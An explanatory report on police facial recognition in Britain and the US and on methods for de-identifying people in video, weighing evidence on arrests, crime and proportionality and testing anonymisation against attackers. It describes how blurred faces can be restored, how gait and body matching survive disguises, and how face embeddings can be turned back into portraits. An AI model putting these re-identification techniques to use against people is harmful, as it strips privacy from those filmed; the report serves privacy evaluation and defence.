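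Some of the cases in which police have used live facial recognition are serious. The Metropolitan Police's *Arrest landmark for Met officers using Live Facial Recognition* describes a man released on bail after a machete robbery that left the victim with life-changing injuries. Officers arrested him in April 2025 after stopping him during a face recognition operation in Stratford. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that the Croydon pilot found a woman who had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years.

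These counts come from the police, who use the technology, and they don't show how many of the same people officers would have found anyway. If the cameras identify someone a week before officers planned to visit their home, the benefit is finding that person one week sooner. The woman from Croydon is a much stronger example, because other methods had failed to find her for two decades.

Finding missing people is also a stated purpose. The Met's policy allows cameras where missing people are likely to be, with a list that includes everyone the force is looking for. But neither its announcement about the court case nor its Croydon results include a count of missing people found.

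The evidence on time saved is equally thin. The Met reports an arrest every 35 minutes but doesn't say how many officers took part. With ten officers, each arrest would take almost six hours of police time. Whether this saves time depends on how long officers would otherwise have spent looking for the same person.

Retrospective searches can save hours of looking through photographs, but they don't always produce a useful lead. Politico's *‘Wholly ineffective and pretty obviously racist’* examined the first year of searches under a 2022 policy in New Orleans and found that they were rarely associated with arrests. The software has improved since then, but it still can't identify someone whose photograph isn't in the gallery.

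### Does crime fall?

The Met reports that crime in the Croydon pilot area fell by 10.5% compared with the same period a year earlier, and that offences against women and girls fell by 21%. It gives no comparison area, so the figures don't show how much of the fall was due to the cameras. The missing calculation is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

A₀ and A₁ are the numbers of crimes before and during the pilot in the area with cameras, and B₀ and B₁ are the same counts for a similar area without them. Suppose crimes fell from 1,000 to 895 in the pilot area, the reported 10.5% drop, and from 1,000 to 920 in the other area. The estimated effect is then −105 − (−80) = −25 crimes, a reduction of 2.5% instead of 10.5%.

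The cameras were also on for only about 101 hours, or just over 2% of the six months, based on 173 arrests at a rate of one every 35 minutes. Arresting a few prolific offenders could still reduce crime when the cameras are off, but so could the extra officers who came with each deployment.

Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that the Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, gave face recognition part of the credit for London's low murder rate in 2025, along with detective work and action against organised crime. The city had 97 murders that year, its lowest rate per person on record. Those figures don't show whether or how much each factor contributed.

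The best controlled evidence comes from *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025), which covers 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. Cities adopted facial recognition in different years, so the study compared changes in cities that had it with changes in cities that did not yet have it. It found lower rates of homicide and serious violence after adoption, with larger reductions in cities that adopted it earlier, and no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent offences.

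This is much better evidence than an arrest count, though the same cities may have improved their policing in other ways at about the same time. It is also of little use for judging street cameras, because US police in those years mainly used face recognition to search stored photographs.

Johnson, Johnson and colleagues reached a less favourable result on race in *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*. They compared 1,136 US cities in 2016 and found higher Black arrest rates and lower White arrest rates where police used facial recognition. Both results can be true, because the first covers only arrests for violence. Johnson and colleagues used data from a single year, so their study can't show whether the gap existed before the police bought the software.

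Smaller studies offer little evidence that face recognition affects violence. In a student thesis comparing Chicago with Milwaukee, Gao found no link between face recognition and homicide, assault or robbery, though a study of one city could easily miss a modest effect. South Wales Police wanted to test whether live face recognition helped prevent crime, but Yeung and Li note that the university researchers evaluating the trials could not quantify any effect.

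### Is it proportionate to scan everyone?

A measure is proportionate if its benefits justify the harm to the people affected. The London court case did not settle whether live face recognition is proportionate, because Thompson and Carlo challenged only how much discretion the policy gave officers.

Supporters point to the harm that dangerous people do while they are free, an argument made in The Spectator. They also say that the effect on everyone else is tiny. Unmatched templates are deleted immediately, police delete each deployment's watchlist within 24 hours, and the software blurs unmatched faces on the officers' screens. In an earlier Welsh case, the Court of Appeal said that the effect on a passer-by who is neither on the watchlist nor stopped is negligible, and that it does not carry more weight because many people experience it.

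The campaigners reply that the intrusion has already happened when the software scans the face, so deletion comes too late. They also argue that assessing harm person by person can miss harm to groups. One person who skips a union meeting may lose little, but if a third of the members stay away, the union may be unable to act. The court's approach of treating each scan as negligible is reasonable if such effects are rare but wrong if they are common, so the disagreement depends partly on the missing evidence about behaviour.

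Deleting face templates does not delete the video they came from, which the Met can keep for up to 31 days, according to Holgate and Farbey. Anyone viewing the video sees unmatched faces blurred, but if the police also keep an unblurred copy, they could compute the deleted templates again.

Face recognition software can check every passer-by against thousands of faces, far more than the few an officer can remember. That difference in scale remains even though police can answer the complaint about mass scanning by pointing out that ordinary CCTV already films the same people and that officers have always looked for wanted faces in crowds.

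The limits on where and why police use it therefore matter more. The Met's policy defines a crime hotspot as an area about 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for that part of London. If the police relied only on crime data, between a quarter and half of all areas could qualify at any one time, and even the safest district would have some. Big Brother Watch says its expert evidence showed that the rule covers the vast majority of the city.

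Police can also widen the purposes they use the cameras for. The groups that wrote to Nottinghamshire Police object to using them against antisocial behaviour by young people, and cite reports that the force already has a list of the worst offenders that includes children as young as 11. The Met has narrowed its rules in one respect. In September 2024, after the legal challenge began, it stopped allowing "victims" and "associates" of people on its list to be added as broad categories.

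Both sides cite public opinion, but on different questions. The Met says that around 80% of Londoners support using face recognition to help keep them safe. A poll commissioned by Liberty found that 48% of people oppose scanning faces on high streets when there is no suspected imminent threat. Someone could hold both views, and 48% is not a majority. Support also depends on the place. An Opinium poll found that most people oppose face recognition in schools, while just over half of UK adults support it in shops.

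The campaigners want to limit live recognition to the most serious and urgent cases and require a judge's approval, as they say EU countries do. Police could still look for a kidnapper, but they would probably miss many routine arrests. In Croydon, 37 of the 173 arrests were for breaking court-imposed conditions. Supporters can reply that some of those conditions, such as an order restricting a sex offender, exist to prevent serious crimes. The Met's totals don't show how many arrests a serious-crime rule would have prevented, but people could work this out if the Met published why each arrested person was on the watchlist.

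## Hiding faces, bodies and gait in video

Deleting face templates gives little protection if the video remains. De-identification changes the video so that people are harder to recognise. A hospital might do this before sharing recordings of operations, or a shop before studying how customers move around. The altered video must still be useful for its purpose. Counting visitors only requires detecting each person, but recognising that someone has fallen requires information about their posture and movement, which also helps to identify them.

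### The attacker a method has to withstand

*SoK* (Amar, Moured and colleagues, 2026), a survey of video anonymisation, assumes a well-informed attacker who has the altered video and knows which method and settings produced it. The attacker may also have reference pictures of the people sought, and can retrain recognition software on altered images or build a network that tries to undo the alteration. If several cameras filmed the scene, the attacker can combine their views.

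These assumptions are plausible because anyone can see that a face is blurred, and an attacker can upload thousands of ordinary photographs to a website that blurs faces automatically and collect the results. In *Fantômas*, Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2022) used pairs like these to train a network to restore the original faces. They found 11 of 15 methods of hiding faces at least partly reversible, counting an attack as successful if face recognition identified more people after the restoration than before. Sometimes the network can reverse the method directly. Where information is missing, it can fill it in from what remains, for example by using the colour of one eye for the other.

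Many published tests use a much weaker attacker, whose software was trained only on unaltered images. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Hanisch, Todt and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a method that cuts every face into blocks and rearranges them in the same order each time. Ordinary face recognition would probably fail, so the method would pass the test, but an attacker who worked out the order could put the blocks back.

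They then measured the effect of retraining, testing on photographs of 1,000 people. After they retrained ArcFace on blurred photographs of 9,000 other people, it identified more than 60% of the blurred test images. All the other recognition systems they tried stayed below 30%.

The weak test was even more misleading for gait. The researchers altered motion-capture recordings of 57 people in several ways, including deleting everything except the legs. Software trained on unaltered walks did no better than guessing on any of the altered recordings. But in the earlier motion-capture experiment, software trained on the legs alone identified every walk correctly.

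Testing on a large group can also make a method seem to protect people better than it does, because each person has more lookalikes. A real attacker may have to choose among only a few people, such as the 12 on a night shift.

### Blurred and covered faces

Blurring mixes each pixel with its neighbours, pixelation replaces blocks of pixels with their average colour, and masking paints over the face. All three usually start with a face detector, and any face it misses stays visible. Bodies also stay visible, so counting people and recognising most actions should still work, but expressions and gaze are largely lost.

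Models can also re-identify people from their bodies when only their faces are hidden. For *How important are faces for person re-identification?* (2020), Dietlmeier, Antony and colleagues blurred the faces in five re-ID collections, including Market-1501 and CUHK03, and tested six models.

| Average over models and collections | mAP | Rank-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 58.07% | 66.69% |
| Blurred faces, models trained on originals | 56.68% | 65.45% |
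| Blurred faces, models retrained on blurred images | 57.44% | 66.25% |

The paper's individual results average somewhat lower than these summary figures, but the drops are almost the same. Painting the face black also made little difference, lowering the best model's rank-1 accuracy on Market-1501 from 95.5% to 94.6%. *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (2024) also found that blurring faces reduced accuracy only slightly.

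Dietlmeier and colleagues concluded that researchers can safely release re-ID datasets with blurred faces, because the images remain just as useful for developing re-ID. But this also means re-ID software can still match the people in them. Blurring protects these people mainly against face recognition, and only if the blur is strong enough.

Researchers disagree about how strong the blurring has to be. An attacker doesn't need to restore the original face, because comparing a blurred face with reference photographs blurred in the same way can be enough to identify it, as the retrained ArcFace showed. Dietlmeier and colleagues argue that heavy blurring destroys the fine detail, so sharpening software can only invent a plausible face. They may be right, but that doesn't rule out matching one blurred image to another.

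### Averaging similar faces

A family of methods called k-same replaces each face with the average of k similar faces. Suppose a pixel on the cheek has a brightness of 100 for Anna, 110 for Beth, 180 for Carl and 190 for Dan. With k = 2, Anna and Beth both get 105, and Carl and Dan both get 185. The method does the same for every other pixel, so Anna and Beth end up with identical faces. An attacker with perfect reference photographs can tell that the face is Anna's or Beth's but has a 1 in 2 chance of guessing which. In general, the chance is at most 1/k.

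An averaged face still looks like a face, so a detector can find it, but averaging smooths out individual expressions. The body is unchanged, so re-identification still works on it.

The guarantee also depends on having just one picture of each person, which is a serious problem for video. If the method averages Anna's face with Beth's in one clip and with Carl's in another, and her coat links the two clips, Anna is the only person who could be in both. Hanisch and colleagues tested k-same on several photographs of each person and averaged the faces with those of a separate set of 200 people, so the guarantee did not apply. Even so, k-same was one of only three methods that kept the retrained ArcFace below 30%.

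### Synthetic faces

Software can replace a face with a synthetic one instead of degrading it. A common approach removes the face, keeps a few landmarks such as the positions of the eyes and mouth, and has a network generate a new face that fits them. The video looks natural and keeps the pose and some of the expression. SafeTriage, one of the methods Amar and colleagues review, transfers a stroke patient's facial movements to a synthetic face so that doctors can still assess them, but those movements may also be characteristic of the patient.

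Synthetic faces can be hard to trace back to the original person. With CIAGAN, an early method for generating them, the retrained ArcFace also stayed below 30%, and retraining made the attack less effective. Hanisch and colleagues suspect this is because CIAGAN gives each training image a different face, which leaves the network little to learn from.

*NullFace* (2025) reports that face recognition re-identified about 0.1% of its altered portraits, and less than 0.4% after an attempt to reverse the change. But the attacker in that test didn't know some of the settings. Amar and colleagues assume an attacker who does, so the low rate doesn't show that the method would withstand their attacker.

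### Replacing the whole body

*Generative Video Anonymization* (Chen, Thaqi and colleagues, 2026) proposes MOSAIC, a method that replaces everyone in a clip. It first finds everything that looks like a person, then uses a vision-language model to reject paintings and statues. It treats doubtful cases as people, because missing a real person would expose them. It then picks new traits for the clip, such as a different age group, skin tone and outfit. Finally, it greys out the original people and uses a video generator to fill in the grey areas across all the frames together.

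Greying out the original pixels prevents the generator from copying them. When the researchers gave it those pixels, body matching on a set of museum videos rose from 12.2% to 23.3%. But the generator still follows each person's outline, which shows their pose, movement and some of their build.

The researchers compared methods on 50 clips from a public video collection. The attacker took an image from the first 40% of an original clip and searched the last 40% of the altered clips for the same person. A random guess would be right about 2% of the time. The last two columns show how many people a standard detector still found and how similarly an action-recognition network scored the original and altered clips.

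| Video | Body match, rank-1 | Face match, rank-1 | Gait match, rank-1 | People still detected | Action similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.0% | 98.4% | 83.0% | – | – |
| Body blurred | 78.7% | 68.2% | 61.7% | 81.3% | 55.8% |
| Body painted grey | 6.1% | 4.1% | 21.3% | 8.1% | 44.8% |
| Synthetic face (DeepPrivacy2) | 97.5% | 22.4% | 76.6% | 96.2% | 85.7% |
| Synthetic body (DeepPrivacy2) | 33.1% | 4.9% | 74.5% | 93.4% | 61.1% |
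| Synthetic body (ReGenHuman) | 63.8% | 26.3% | 70.2% | 91.9% | 77.6% |
| Synthetic body (MOSAIC) | 24.5% | 4.9% | 42.6% | 89.5% | 60.7% |

Replacing only the face leaves body matching as accurate as before. Painting people grey works best against body and face matching, but the detector then finds hardly anyone, so the video is almost useless for automatic counting. The grey shape also preserves the body's outline, which gait matching can use. Gait matching was still right 21.3% of the time, and would probably do better with software designed to cut out the grey areas. A plain rectangle over the whole person would hide the outline too.

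People can still be counted when synthetic bodies replace their own, but MOSAIC preserves posture less well than DeepPrivacy2. On a standard measure of how closely the joints line up with the original, where 1 is perfect, MOSAIC scores 0.54 and DeepPrivacy2 scores 0.88. However, DeepPrivacy2 generates each frame separately, so a person's appearance flickers.

MOSAIC's 24.5% comes from only 50 clips, so it could easily be off by ten points. The figure would probably be higher for a determined attacker, because none of the recognition software had been trained on altered video. Chen and colleagues name adaptive attackers as a next step. *ReGenHuman* (2026) likewise tested its method against a pretrained re-ID model released by others.

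*Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) also used an attacker trained only on original images. On still images from CUHK03, its synthetic replacements cut the attacker's rank-1 accuracy from 62.4% to 16.9%, and blurring cut it to 9.4%. Blurring protected people far less in the video test. The two tests used different images and blurring methods, so knowing only that a person has been blurred tells us little about how well they are protected.

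Some methods deliberately keep part of a person's appearance. Bharadwaj, Danier and colleagues (2026) do this in *StablePrivacy* so that altered video remains useful for training other software. Their method feeds a lightly altered version of the original into the image generator, which carries over some information about the type and colour of clothes. They acknowledge that re-ID models use these cues.

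### Gait survives a new body

A synthetic body normally copies the original pose in every frame, so it also copies the walk. *Privacy Beyond the Face* (2025) tested this on indoor video of ten people, taken from 2.8 metres up, about the height of an ordinary ceiling camera. The people walked in different directions, carried objects and changed clothes. The researchers replaced their bodies using DeepPrivacy2, extracted 17 body points from each frame of the original and anonymised video, and trained gait-recognition networks on those points.

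The replacement moved points on the head by less than 5 pixels on average and points on the arms and legs by up to about 13. The shifts were fairly consistent, so the walk kept its rhythm. The software identified 83.4% to 95% of the walks of people it had not trained on. A network trained on original video lost only 2 to 6 percentage points of accuracy when tested on altered video.

The study had only ten people and used seven of them for training. That left three to tell apart, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. The study also doesn't clearly describe a test that matches an altered walk against a gallery of original ones, as an attacker with reference footage would do.

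The comparison by Chen and colleagues fills that gap. When their gait software matched original clips to versions with DeepPrivacy2's synthetic bodies, it was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 83.0% for unaltered video. Together, the two studies are good evidence that this kind of body replacement leaves gait largely recognisable, at least within one recording session.

### Changing the walk itself

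Hiding a person's identity in gait video requires altering the body's outline or movement. Early methods added noise to silhouettes or warped them. Amar and colleagues describe one such method that changed the outline but barely affected walking speed or step timing. Larger changes can make the walk look unnatural or make the video useless to a doctor.

Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GaitProtector*, make one person's silhouettes look to the software like somebody else's. The method starts with 30 silhouettes and a video generator trained beforehand on other material. It converts the silhouettes into the generator's internal code, adjusts the code 50 times and turns the result back into silhouettes. Each adjustment aims to reduce

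L = 1.5 × (1 − cos(p, t)) + 0.1 × cos(p, s)

where p, t and s are the gait embeddings of the protected walk, the target person's walk and the original walk. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Suppose the protected walk starts out identical to the original, with a cosine of 1, and has a cosine of 0.3 with the target. L is then 1.5 × 0.7 + 0.1 = 1.15. If the adjustments bring these values to 0.4 and 0.8, L falls to 0.34. The generator helps to keep the result looking like a person walking.

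The researchers used a black-box test, in which the method had no access to the network used to evaluate it. They rotated three gait-recognition models through the roles, using two to guide the changes and the third as the attacker. The guiding models were also trained on different data from the attacker. The test covered 120 walks by 15 people from the CASIA-B dataset.

The attacker converts every silhouette to pure black and white, which removes faint grey pixels. This makes it a little stronger, because a hiding method could otherwise use those pixels to fool a network without really changing the shape.

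| Attacking model | Correct before | Correct after | Identified as the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGaitV2 | 89.6% | 15.0% | 56.7% |
| SwinGait | 85.9% | 13.3% | 53.3% |
| GaitBase | 86.1% | 31.7% | 32.5% |
| Average | 87.2% | 20.0% | 47.5% |

The paper's summary gives only the DeepGaitV2 result, 15.0%, but the average was 20.0%, and GaitBase still identified almost a third of the walks. Without the conversion to black and white, the average was 17.8%, so the method doesn't depend much on faint grey pixels. However, the attacker never retrained on protected walks, and experiments by Hanisch and colleagues suggest that retraining could make a large difference.

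A simpler method that edits only the person's outline hid people better than GaitProtector, with 5.0% still identified, but it did more damage to medical information. On a separate set of walks, software for detecting scoliosis, a curvature of the spine, was right 91.4% of the time with the originals, 74.2% after GaitProtector and 59.3% after the simpler method. Even the drop to 74.2% would be a considerable loss for a clinic.

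Making one person walk like another also puts the other person at risk if they are real, because recognition software may attribute someone else's movements to them. Duan and colleagues recommend using synthetic targets or people who have consented. The method is also slow. Thirty frames take about three minutes on a powerful graphics card, so a minute of walking at 25 frames a second would take two and a half hours. Because it produces silhouettes rather than ordinary video, the method is more useful to researchers who share gait data than to a shop with security cameras.

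### When several cameras film the same person

Only four of the 38 entries in the comparison table by Amar and colleagues cover several cameras. Most methods treat video as a series of flat images and cannot match a body part in one view to the same part in another. Developers also lack suitable test material because most collections contain still images or short clips of single scenes.

Disguising a person differently in each camera view can reveal information about them. Suppose two cameras film the same doorway, and the software turns a visitor into a man in a green coat on one and a woman in a red jacket on the other. An attacker can tell from the time and position that both are the same visitor, then ignore the details that differ as invented and focus on those that match, such as stride length. The two views may also show different parts of the person's real shape, which together identify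 them better than either view alone.

More cameras also mean more chances to miss a face. In three of the collections that Dietlmeier and colleagues used, the face detector missed roughly one face in ten. If the misses were independent, a person filmed once by each of five cameras would have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of appearing unblurred at least once.

DisguisOR, a method for hiding faces in operating-room video, avoids inconsistent replacement faces by building a three-dimensional model of each person from several cameras. It puts a new face on the model and draws that face into every camera's view. The method needs cameras that measure depth as well as colour, and it is too slow for live use.

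If a customer has the same synthetic face and clothes on every camera, a shop can study their route, but anyone who identifies them once can link them to all the footage with that disguise. Giving people a new disguise on each visit would limit how much footage one identification would reveal, as long as nobody can match the disguises or reverse them with a key.

### What people can do for themselves

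A mask, hat or sunglasses can hide much of the face, though a mask that covers only the mouth and nose leaves the eyes and forehead visible to face recognition. Changing clothes and choosing common ones both make body matching harder.

Changing several things at once works better than changing one. In gait tests by Zou and colleagues, a coat, umbrella, bag and fast walk together lowered recognition accuracy much more than a coat alone, though accuracy stayed far above chance. Leaving the phone at home also helps, as does putting on a mask or changing coats out of view of any camera.

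People can also try to hide from face search engines by altering photographs before posting them. The tool Fawkes makes small changes to a picture that are meant to mislead any face recognition system trained on it. In tests by Hanisch and colleagues, most systems still identified 30% to 60% of the altered photographs, and the retrained ArcFace identified more than 60%. With fewer people to choose from, it identified altered photographs as well as unaltered ones.

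Even a better tool would protect only the pictures a person alters with it. A search engine may have older photographs of that person, and friends, employers and sports clubs may post new ones. Clothes with patterns designed to confuse cameras are limited too, because the designer can't know which software a camera uses.

### Protection that wears off

Recognition software keeps improving, but an altered picture stays the same after it is posted. An attacker who saved a picture in 2015 could try to match it again with the far more accurate software of 2024, or with software retrained on pictures altered by the same method. This is why Todt and colleagues point to earlier work on face anonymisation that treats robustness over time as a requirement.

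Methods that remove information should last longer than those that mislead a particular network. If an operator covers a face with a solid block and deletes the original, no later software can recover the face from that image, though it may still match the body. A photograph altered with Fawkes still contains the whole face. An operator can later replace a weak disguise with a stronger one in video it still controls, but not in copies that other people have already downloaded.

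## Matching people with less biometric data

An operator that replaces everyone in its video with synthetic people who keep changing usually can no longer match the real people. Other designs keep some matching but store or reveal less about the people matched. Most of these designs protect people from a thief who copies the database or a company that runs searches on someone else's behalf. Few protect people from the operator, because the operator wants to know the result of the match.

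### Pictures that only one model can match

Zhang, Ye and Yang (2022), in *Learnable Privacy-Preserving Anonymization for Pedestrian Images*, built an early system that stores pictures of pedestrians in a disguised form. They trained three networks together. One makes each picture look blurred, pixelated or noisy, another restores the original, and a re-ID network matches people in both forms. Training penalises the disguising network when either of the others fails, so it learns to keep details that software can use but viewers can't easily see. Police could search the disguised pictures and restore only those they need.

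An ordinary re-ID model ranked the right person first in 95.7% of searches on the original Market-1501 pictures, but in only 18.4% on the blur-style disguised versions. The specially trained model reached 89.2% on the disguised pictures. People asked whether two pictures showed the same person were right 92% of the time for originals and 82% for disguised pictures, a smaller drop than the ordinary model's. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

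The system's main weakness is that anyone who can run the disguising network can train another network to reverse it. Many other ways of hiding faces have the same weakness. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried this attack in *PixelFade*. Their restored pictures scored 0.94 on SSIM, a measure of similarity to the original that gives identical pictures a score of 1. The system's own restoring network scored 0.92, so an outsider could restore the pictures about as well as the police.

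PixelFade, their alternative, turns each picture into something close to random noise while keeping its embedding almost the same. For an original picture x, it looks for a protected picture x′ that solves

minimise ‖x′ − η‖² subject to ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖² ≤ 0.03

where η is a picture of pure noise, f is the authorised re-ID network and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared differences. The software replaces some of the pixels with noise, adjusts the picture until its embedding is close enough to the original's, then replaces more pixels. It does this for 100 steps. The method works because a network can respond to patterns of pixels that look meaningless to people.

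The table shows searches in which both the query and the gallery are in the same form.

| Pictures | Market-1501, rank-1 | MSMT17, rank-1 | CUHK03, rank-1 | SSIM after attack, Market-1501 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.7% | 68.6% | 67.3% | – |
| Whole picture blurred | 67.3% | 15.2% | 8.2% | 0.69 |
| Reversible disguise (2022), blur style | 89.2% | 48.7% | 33.2% | 0.94 |
| PixelFade | 94.2% | 62.7% | 63.1% | 0.18 |

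PixelFade is better on both counts, but the test of the attack measured only how closely the restored pictures resembled the originals, not whether software could match them. The attacker in that test could use PixelFade but not the re-ID network inside it. Anyone who has that network can match the protected pictures without restoring them. Given an ordinary photograph as the query, it found the right person in the protected Market-1501 gallery 95.0% of the time. PixelFade therefore protects people from a thief who gets only the pictures, but not from the operator or a thief who also gets the network.

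Some related designs use a different kind of camera or a secret key. *Person Re-Identification without Identification via Event Anonymization* (2023) uses an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of complete frames, and alters its output before re-ID. The researchers trained a network to reverse the alteration, but it failed to restore the images correctly. *Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025) replaces faces so that only someone with a secret key can restore them. Recovery failed if even one bit of the key was wrong, but whoever holds the key can still restore everyone's face.

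### Turning a template back into a face

A stolen embedding may be enough to produce a recognisable portrait, even if the operator has deleted all its pictures and kept only the embeddings. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (Han, Li and Denzler, 2026) assumes an attacker who has stolen an embedding and can submit pictures to the same face recognition system and see the resulting embeddings.

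The attacker starts with a public image generator that makes portraits from a different network's embeddings. To convert the target network's embeddings into the kind the generator uses, the attacker runs public photographs through both networks and trains a small third network on the resulting pairs. In the experiment, each pass through the training photographs took about three hours on one graphics card. After training, producing a portrait took 2.6 seconds.

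The researchers made five portraits for each of 1,000 photographs of people who were not in the training set. They tested the portraits on four other face recognition systems, set to accept 1% of strangers. The systems accepted an average of 83.7% of portraits made from an ordinary network's embeddings. Four networks designed to protect privacy, mostly by altering the picture before recognition, were not much safer: the systems accepted 67.6% to 84.4% of portraits made from their embeddings. One of these four was an earlier design by the same researchers.

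Most of these tests used high-quality celebrity photographs. With small pictures, the average acceptance rate fell to 63.3%, so embeddings from distant street cameras would probably give worse portraits. The 1% threshold is also much more lenient than those police use. But splitting an embedding between servers offers limited protection, because the attack still fooled one of the systems about a third of the time with less than 30% of the embedding.

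*DiffMI* (2025) argues that any portrait recognisable as the same person is a privacy breach, even if the pose and background differ from the original photograph. Some of those details can leak too. *ID2image* (Li, Smith and Huber, 2023) found that face embeddings contain information about pose, lighting, glasses and hats, although the networks are supposed to ignore it.

These attacks are on faces. A body embedding has to describe clothes and build to be useful for matching, so it probably reveals both, even if nobody can reconstruct a convincing picture of the person from it.

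### Templates that an operator can replace

Someone whose face data is stolen can't replace their face the way they would a password. Revocable templates are meant to solve this by storing a version of the embedding that has been transformed using a secret.

In a simplified system where each embedding has only two numbers, an embedding can be drawn as an arrow on a page. Suppose someone's enrolment photograph gives an arrow at 50 degrees and a later photograph gives one at 55. The system turns every arrow by a secret angle, here 90 degrees, so it stores 140 and compares it with 145. The gap is still 5 degrees, so matching works as before. If a thief steals the stored template, the operator changes the secret angle to 200 degrees and stores 250, which the stolen 140 no longer matches. But a thief who also knows the old secret angle can recover the original 50, so real systems use transformations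 that are meant to be hard to reverse.

Han and colleagues tested three such transformations. PolyProtect combines the embedding's numbers using polynomials, SlerpFace rotates the embedding towards random noise, and MLP-Hash passes it through a random network and reduces each output to a 0 or a 1. They trained their attack on transformed embeddings from one of the privacy-protecting networks.

| Protection | Portraits accepted, average of four systems | Lowest | Highest |
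|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 66.5% | 98.3% |
| PolyProtect | 19.6% | 5.6% | 50.3% |
| SlerpFace | 28.0% | 7.8% | 79.4% |
| MLP-Hash | 66.2% | 54.7% | 82.1% |

MLP-Hash looks weak partly because the researchers tested it with the same secret for everybody. It is meant to use a different secret for each person, and sharing one gave their network a single fixed transformation to learn.

A phone checks for one known person, so it can apply that person's secret. A street camera films people who haven't been identified, so the system must either try every secret on the watchlist, which takes longer, or use one secret for everyone, the setting where MLP-Hash did badly. Replacing stolen templates also can't undo the theft if the thief has already made a portrait from them.

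### Comparing encrypted embeddings

Ordinary encryption protects a stored template, but the computer has to decrypt it before each comparison. Homomorphic encryption allows the computer to add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them:

Dec(Enc(a) ⊕ Enc(b)) = a + b and Dec(Enc(a) ⊗ Enc(b)) = a × b

Here Enc encrypts, Dec decrypts, and ⊕ and ⊗ are operations on the encrypted numbers. These operations are enough to compare embeddings, because the similarity of two embeddings of length 1 is the sum a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … over all their numbers. A company can therefore compare a passer-by's encrypted embedding with an encrypted watchlist and return encrypted scores without seeing a face or an unencrypted embedding.

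The main drawback of matching encrypted embeddings is that it is slow. With 512 numbers per embedding and 18,000 watchlist images, checking each passer-by takes about 9 million multiplications. An ordinary computer can do these in a fraction of a second without encryption, but encrypted multiplication is far slower. If each encrypted comparison took a hundredth of a second, checking one person would take three minutes. Processing many numbers in one operation can greatly reduce this time.

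Han and colleagues say encrypted matching takes a lot of computation and reduces accuracy. The loss of accuracy isn't inevitable, because the encrypted calculation gives the same score as the unencrypted one, apart from small rounding errors. Shortening or rounding the embeddings to save time can lower accuracy further.

Encryption hides the data being compared but not the result. When the police decrypt the scores, they still learn that a particular person passed the station at 8:14. Amar and colleagues left cryptographic methods out of their survey of video anonymisation for this reason.

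*Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) describes attacks that can reveal a face from similarity scores alone, without an embedding. The attacker submits a picture, changes it slightly, keeps changes that raise the score, and repeats this until the picture resembles the enrolled person. A system that returns only "match" or "no match" and limits the number of searches is harder to attack.

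### Why noise and recognition conflict

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one person. A method M satisfies it if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means more privacy. One person's data can make a result at most about 11% more likely at ε = 0.1, and at most about 7.4 times as likely at ε = 2. δ allows a small exception to this limit and is often around one in 100,000.

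This works well for counts. If a station publishes that 4,212 people used an entrance, one passenger changes the total by at most one. Random noise that typically changes the total by about two is enough for ε = 0.5.

An embedding is much harder to protect because all of it depends on one person. The noise has to hide the difference between any two people. For embeddings of length 1, a standard formula gives the noise needed on each number, measured as a standard deviation:

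s = 2 × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

The 2 at the front is the largest possible distance between two such embeddings. Suppose a query has a similarity of 0.8 with the right person's stored embedding and 0.3 with a stranger's, and the operator adds noise to both stored embeddings. The table uses a δ of one in 100,000. The proof of this formula covers only ε up to 1, so the values of ε are rough.

| Noise on each number | Approximate ε | Chance that the right person scores higher |
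|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 76% |
| 2 | 5 | 57% |
| 4.8 | 2 | 53% |

At ε = 2, recognition is little better than chance even when choosing between two people, while at ε = 97 the privacy guarantee is too weak to be meaningful. Better software can't remove this conflict between privacy and recognition, because a strong guarantee requires the stored embedding to be nearly as likely to have come from anyone else, while recognition needs it to identify one person.

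Repeated sightings weaken the protection further. If a tracker links 25 noisy embeddings to the same person, averaging them cuts the noise from 0.5 to 0.1. In the example, this raises the chance of choosing the right person from 76% to over 99.9%. By simple addition, 13 sightings at ε = 0.3 each have a total ε of 3.9. If the operator's limit is 4, a commuter filmed four times a day will reach it on the fourth day, and the system should then stop storing new embeddings of that person. It can still search existing noisy embeddings any number of times without adding to the total, as long as it doesn't draw new noise.

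### What CityGuard measures

*CityGuard* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a re-ID system for city cameras that adds this kind of noise to embeddings before storing them. The system also uses the cameras' approximate positions to improve matching. Its reported rank-1 accuracy on Market-1501 is 97.5% without noise, 90.8% at ε = 2 and 82.3% at ε = 0.5.

These results don't fit the guarantee. For embeddings of length 1 at ε = 2, the paper's formula requires noise of about 4.8 on each number. With that much noise, choosing between even two people is little better than chance, and Market-1501 requires choosing among hundreds. To reach 90.8%, the system must have used far less noise, so the real protection would be much weaker than ε = 2 suggests. Scaling the embeddings doesn't change this, because the required noise scales with them.

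The paper's total for repeated searches also looks wrong. It gives an ε of at most 4.0 for 100 searches at 0.3 each. Its formula for the total, with k searches and a small allowance δ′, is

ε_total = kε + ε√(2k ln(1/δ′))

With δ′ at one in 100,000, this comes to 30 + 14.4, or about 44. In another example in the paper, 0.03 per search correctly gives 4.58, so the error may be a misplaced decimal point.

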